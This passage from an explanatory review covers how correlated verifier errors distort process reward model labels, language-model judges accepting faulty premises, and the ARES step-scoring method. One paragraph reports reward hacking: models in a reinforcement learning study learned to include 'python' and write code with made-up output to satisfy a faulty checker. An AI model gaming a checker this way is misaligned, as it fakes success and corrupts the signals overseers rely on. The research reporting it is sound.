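When the first step is wrong, the lenient verifier gets an average of 3.7 out of ten absolute labels wrong, but few chains have three or four wrong labels. In 60% of chains, the verifier catches the error and all ten labels are right, while in 33% all ten are wrong. If labels were wrong independently at the same average rate, all ten would be wrong in only about one chain in 23,000.

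A PRM can learn fairly well from independent mistakes. If a step has probability q of being correct, and each label has probability η of being flipped, the share of such steps labeled 1 is

η + (1 − 2η)q

This still rises with q as long as η is below 0.5, so the PRM learns to score good steps above bad ones, and with enough examples the flips average out. But the flips still add noise to training updates. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) calculates that, once a PRM has reached its best possible settings, the average squared update is proportional to q(1 − q) without flips and to (1 − 4η)q(1 − q) + η with them. For a step that is certainly correct, this is zero without flips and η with them, so every remaining update is noise.

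Labels that are wrong together also contain less information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this for panels of AI judges with a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Here k is the number of judges, φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors, and n_eff is the number of independent judges who would provide the same information. In the example, the errors in the ten labels have an average correlation of about 0.94. Applied loosely to these labels, the formula gives an n_eff of 1.1, so the ten training labels provide roughly one independent judgement about whether the chain is sound.

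Collecting more chains would solve that problem, but it wouldn't correct a bias against late steps. In fully correct chains of 20 steps, the verifier that is right 95% of the time would produce wrong absolute labels for 39% of steps. The error rate rises from 5% at the first step to 64% at the last, so most labels are 0s from step 14 onward, whereas evenly spread mistakes would still leave mostly 1s at every position. More chains labeled this way would only strengthen a PRM's tendency to score late steps as bad.

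A verifier that always misses the same kind of error creates a similar bias. Suppose the lenient verifier misses all mistakes with units, which make up 40% of errors, and catches all the others. Nearly every step that builds on a mistake with units then gets a 1, and the PRM learns to score such chains highly. If the misses were random, steps after a mistake with units would get mostly 0s, like steps after any other mistake.

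Labels from sampled continuations can have this problem too. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* points out that a correct step can get a 0 because the sampling model's later reasoning fails. If the model can't finish a certain type of problem, all the correct steps in solutions to those problems will tend to get zeros.

Reinforcement learning experiments support the distinction between random and repeated mistakes, although they reward final answers or finished programs instead of labeling steps. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals, using an answer-checking program with deliberate faults. Random faults slowed training but barely changed final accuracy. The same was true when the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format.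 But when the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and also concluded that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. In one of these studies, a model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. Tolerance varies between models, however, and a different model collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions.

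Mistakes that occur together don't always do more harm than independent ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write programs and reversed 10% of the test results. When they reversed each result independently, one model finished with a score of 0.852. When they reversed all the results for a group of answers to the same problem, it finished with 0.883, almost the same as the 0.884 it reached without errors.

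This happens because the training method compares the answers within a group. A reversed group pushes the model toward wrong answers, but nine groups in ten push it toward right ones. Plesner and colleagues also chose which groups to reverse afresh each time, so the verifier did not keep making the same mistakes. They ran some settings only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that the main danger for training is a verifier that repeats its mistake on similar text.

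### Whether judges accept a faulty premise

The calculations so far assume that the verifier judges each step on its own. Many verifiers read the whole chain, so an earlier error could also change how they judge later steps.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an artificial logic puzzle. A chain uses a rule that doesn't exist to derive a symbol, then applies a real rule to that symbol. The judge, a language model that saw the whole chain, marked the first of these steps wrong and gave the second full marks. The verdicts alone can't show whether the judge had come to accept the false result or was judging conditional correctness, by which the second step is correct.

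The same uncertainty affects the poor results of whole-solution judges on inherited errors in the PARC experiments. The evidence is clearer that models accept false premises when they have to continue a solution themselves. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, changed one intermediate value in a chain and had a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, continue from there. The model flagged the false value only 34% of the time. When the change came late in the chain, the model reached the right answer in 34.5% of cases, compared with 97.9% when the value was missing. It could usually work out a missing value but tended to use a wrong one without checking it.

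In a separate test of judges, the largest judge flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact and only 4.7% of those with a missing step. The three smaller judges showed no clear difference, and one passed almost everything. Madiraju had wrongly expected the judges to be more lenient towards invented facts. The low flagging rates don't necessarily show that the judges believed the invented facts, because the judges were asked whether the answer followed.

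*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the mistakes Qwen3-8B made as a verifier on ProcessBench. When the model wrongly accepted a step, its written reasoning tended to repeat the step's calculation instead of redoing it. In one case, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, and the verifier agreed, although the correct result is x + 59.

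Zhou and colleagues also made the verifier stricter or more lenient by altering its internal activations just before it wrote about a step. When stricter, it caught more errors but rejected more correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the verifier may lean towards a verdict before it writes out its check. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's o4-mini, which used phrases such as "directly follows" when it wrongly accepted an altered step.

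Judges can also fill gaps in an argument. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a step draws a conclusion from two facts but leaves out the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language models judging it accepted it. *LogicGraph* suggests that the models supplied the missing rule.

An earlier verdict might influence the next one even if the judge never relies on the faulty step. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of AI judges that can run their own checks, suggests that a hint about the expected verdict can affect which checks a judge runs and how it interprets the results, especially when no single test settles the matter. The researchers inferred this from differences between datasets and did not measure the effect. If they are right, showing a judge the verdicts on earlier steps could bias its next verdict.

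*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence about people. Each of the 800 participants read an AI's reasoning about a moral question and an accompanying image. Participants noticed 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations.

Participants who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 given for sound explanations. Those who noticed an error rated it 1.99. This fits the idea that once a reader misses an error, the rest of the argument seems as good as any other. But people who already trusted the system may have looked less carefully, so the comparison doesn't show that missing the error kept trust high. Participants also judged the explanation as a whole, so the study doesn't show whether they accepted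 later steps because of an earlier false one.

A more direct test would be to ask a judge, after it marks the £30 total in the shopping chain as correct, what the pens cost. It should still answer £12 if it applied the conditional rule, but would answer £14 if it had accepted the false premise. None of these studies includes such a test.

### Weighting earlier steps by how far to trust them

ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), a method proposed by You et al., judges each step using only the earlier claims it has accepted. It uses an entailment model, usually a language model, to estimate the probability that a set of premises supports a claim.

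A strict definition of soundness, which requires every step to follow with certainty from the claims before it, works poorly when the entailment model assigns intermediate probabilities. Suppose the model gives "The pens cost £14" a probability of 0.2. The total of £30 follows only if the judge keeps this claim as a premise, but neither keeping nor removing the claim reflects its probability of 0.2.

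ARES tries both choices, in proportion to their probability, by working through the chain many times:

1. At the start of a run, it includes each fact from the problem with a set probability (0.95 in the main experiments).
2. The entailment model estimates the probability that the next step follows from the claims included so far.
3. ARES adds the step to the premises with that probability, or leaves it out, and moves on to the next step.
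4. After all the runs, a step's score is its average probability.

The exact score of step k is

τₖ = Σ Pr[α] × E(C(α), cₖ), with the sum taken over every α

Here α is one choice of which earlier claims to include, Pr[α] is the probability of that choice, and E(C(α), cₖ) is the probability that the included claims support step k.

Suppose ARES always includes the problem's facts when it scores the shopping chain. The entailment model gives step 2 a probability of 0.2, and every other probability it gives is 0 or 1. ARES then keeps the £14 in 20% of the runs, and steps 4 and 5 follow only in those runs. The seven scores are therefore 1, 0.2, 1, 0.2, 0.2, 1 and 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, these give the same labels as the dependence rule, including a 1 for the recheck.

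ARES also avoids counting the same doubt twice. If a later step used both the price of the pens and the total, multiplying their scores would give 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In ARES, the two claims are either both present or both absent, so the step would get 0.2.

A step with 20 earlier claims has more than a million possible choices of premises, so ARES samples them. For m steps, You and colleagues prove that if the number of runs N satisfies

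N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

then every estimated score is within ε of its exact value, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten steps and values of 0.1 for both ε and δ, this requires 265 runs.

The guarantee covers sampling error, not whether the steps are true. If the entailment model gives a probability of 1 to the claim that the pens cost £14, every run includes that claim, and steps 4 and 5 both score 1. More runs would only estimate that misleading score more precisely. ARES therefore can't help with errors that the entailment model rates as very likely to be correct.

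In the main experiments, You and colleagues compared ARES with simpler ways of using the same language model. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini as macro-F1 scores (out of 100), which average the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps:

| What the model saw | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees | CaptainCookRecipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 64.0 | 70.8 | 90.3 | 63.3 |
| One step and all earlier claims | 59.6 | 69.9 | 49.1 | 42.8 |
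| One step and the original facts | 48.4 | 59.4 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| The whole chain at once | 64.3 | 38.1 | 62.8 | 53.0 |

The researchers tested ARES on two existing benchmarks, PRMBench and DeltaBench, and on two they built so that mistakes would spread. In ClaimTrees, for example, they removed one rule from a logic puzzle, which made every step from that point on unsound. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES kept a score of at least 89, while the other methods fell to between 30 and 40.

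ARES had a much smaller advantage on the existing benchmarks. According to the paper's text, it scored highest on PRMBench, but in the results table it is level with judging the whole chain at once. You et al. explain that few errors spread in these datasets and that the labels don't always record it when they do. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ARES came first only on ClaimTrees.

As in the PARC experiments, the comparison partly reflects the labeling rule. The ClaimTrees labels follow the dependence rule, while a model that sees all earlier claims is asked only whether the next one follows. A fairer comparison would have a program mark as wrong every step that relies on one the model marked wrong. ARES with yes-or-no verdicts comes close to this, but the researchers report that it worked better with probabilities.

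With a PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, as its entailment model, ARES scored 73.3 on ten-step ClaimTrees chains, compared with 59.4 for ordinary PRM scoring. But giving the PRM one step and all earlier claims scored 71.5, so most of the improvement came from changing the PRM's input rather than from weighting the steps.

In another test, each method had to choose between a correct solution and an altered copy. Using the last step's score, ARES chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 24% for the model that saw all earlier claims. The 24% is below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because ties counted as failures. Ties can occur because the last step can follow from its premises in both solutions. When the methods used the average score, the model that saw all earlier claims did better, with 79% to ARES's 73%.

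### What the remedies cost

PARC shows a judge only the premises of each step, using three model calls per step. This hides unrelated mistakes, but the judge still sees any false premise that the step uses.

*VeriCoT* (2025) adds a check on the premises. It translates the steps into formal logic and lists the premises they need. A language model then judges whether each premise comes from the source text or is acceptable as common sense. This could catch a false premise that a step-by-step check would leave unchecked. However, the model that lists the premises can invent or omit some, and the check on the premises can miss these errors.

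Judging each step separately and combining the verdicts by rule takes less compute. It needs one call per step and a record of which earlier steps each one uses, and the calls can run at the same time. The main drawback is that the verdicts must be very accurate. Each verdict has to be right 99.5% of the time for the last absolute label in a correct ten-step chain to be right 95% of the time.

Taking a majority vote among several judges could make each verdict more accurate. If three independent judges are each right 95% of the time, their majority is right 99.3% of the time, which raises the figure for the last label from 60% to 93%. But AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they provided only about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the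 time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost always have been right. Many of those questions were ambiguous even for people, so agreement between judges may be better evidence of a correct verdict on arithmetic.

Keeping probabilities helps when they reflect the verifier's uncertainty. Suppose the verifier gives each correct step a probability of 0.95. In a ten-step chain where each step depends on the one before, ARES would give the last step a score of about 0.60, which always passes a cutoff of 0.5. If the verifier instead gave separate yes-or-no verdicts that were each right 95% of the time, the last step would fail in about 40% of correct chains. The ARES score keeps falling in longer chains, and the fourteenth step would fall below the cutoff. A developer therefore has to choose the cutoff carefully, and You and colleagues chose a separate one for each dataset.

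Probabilities also take more computation. ARES reused answers to repeated questions, so it needed only 3% to 31% of the theoretical number of samples. Cutting the number of runs for a ten-step chain from 265 to 17 lowered the score on DeltaBench only from 70.8 to 68.7, and on PRMBench from 64.0 to 59.5. But with 17 runs, the guarantee allows an error of 0.4 in a score between 0 and 1, which is too loose to be very useful. ARES also has to judge the steps in order, because the premises for each step depend on the results of the earlier ones.

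A developer who can run only a few extra checks should usually check the early steps that many later steps depend on, because a wrong verdict there can make the most labels wrong. For arithmetic, a calculator would be a better second check than another language model, because it is less likely to repeat the first model's mistake.
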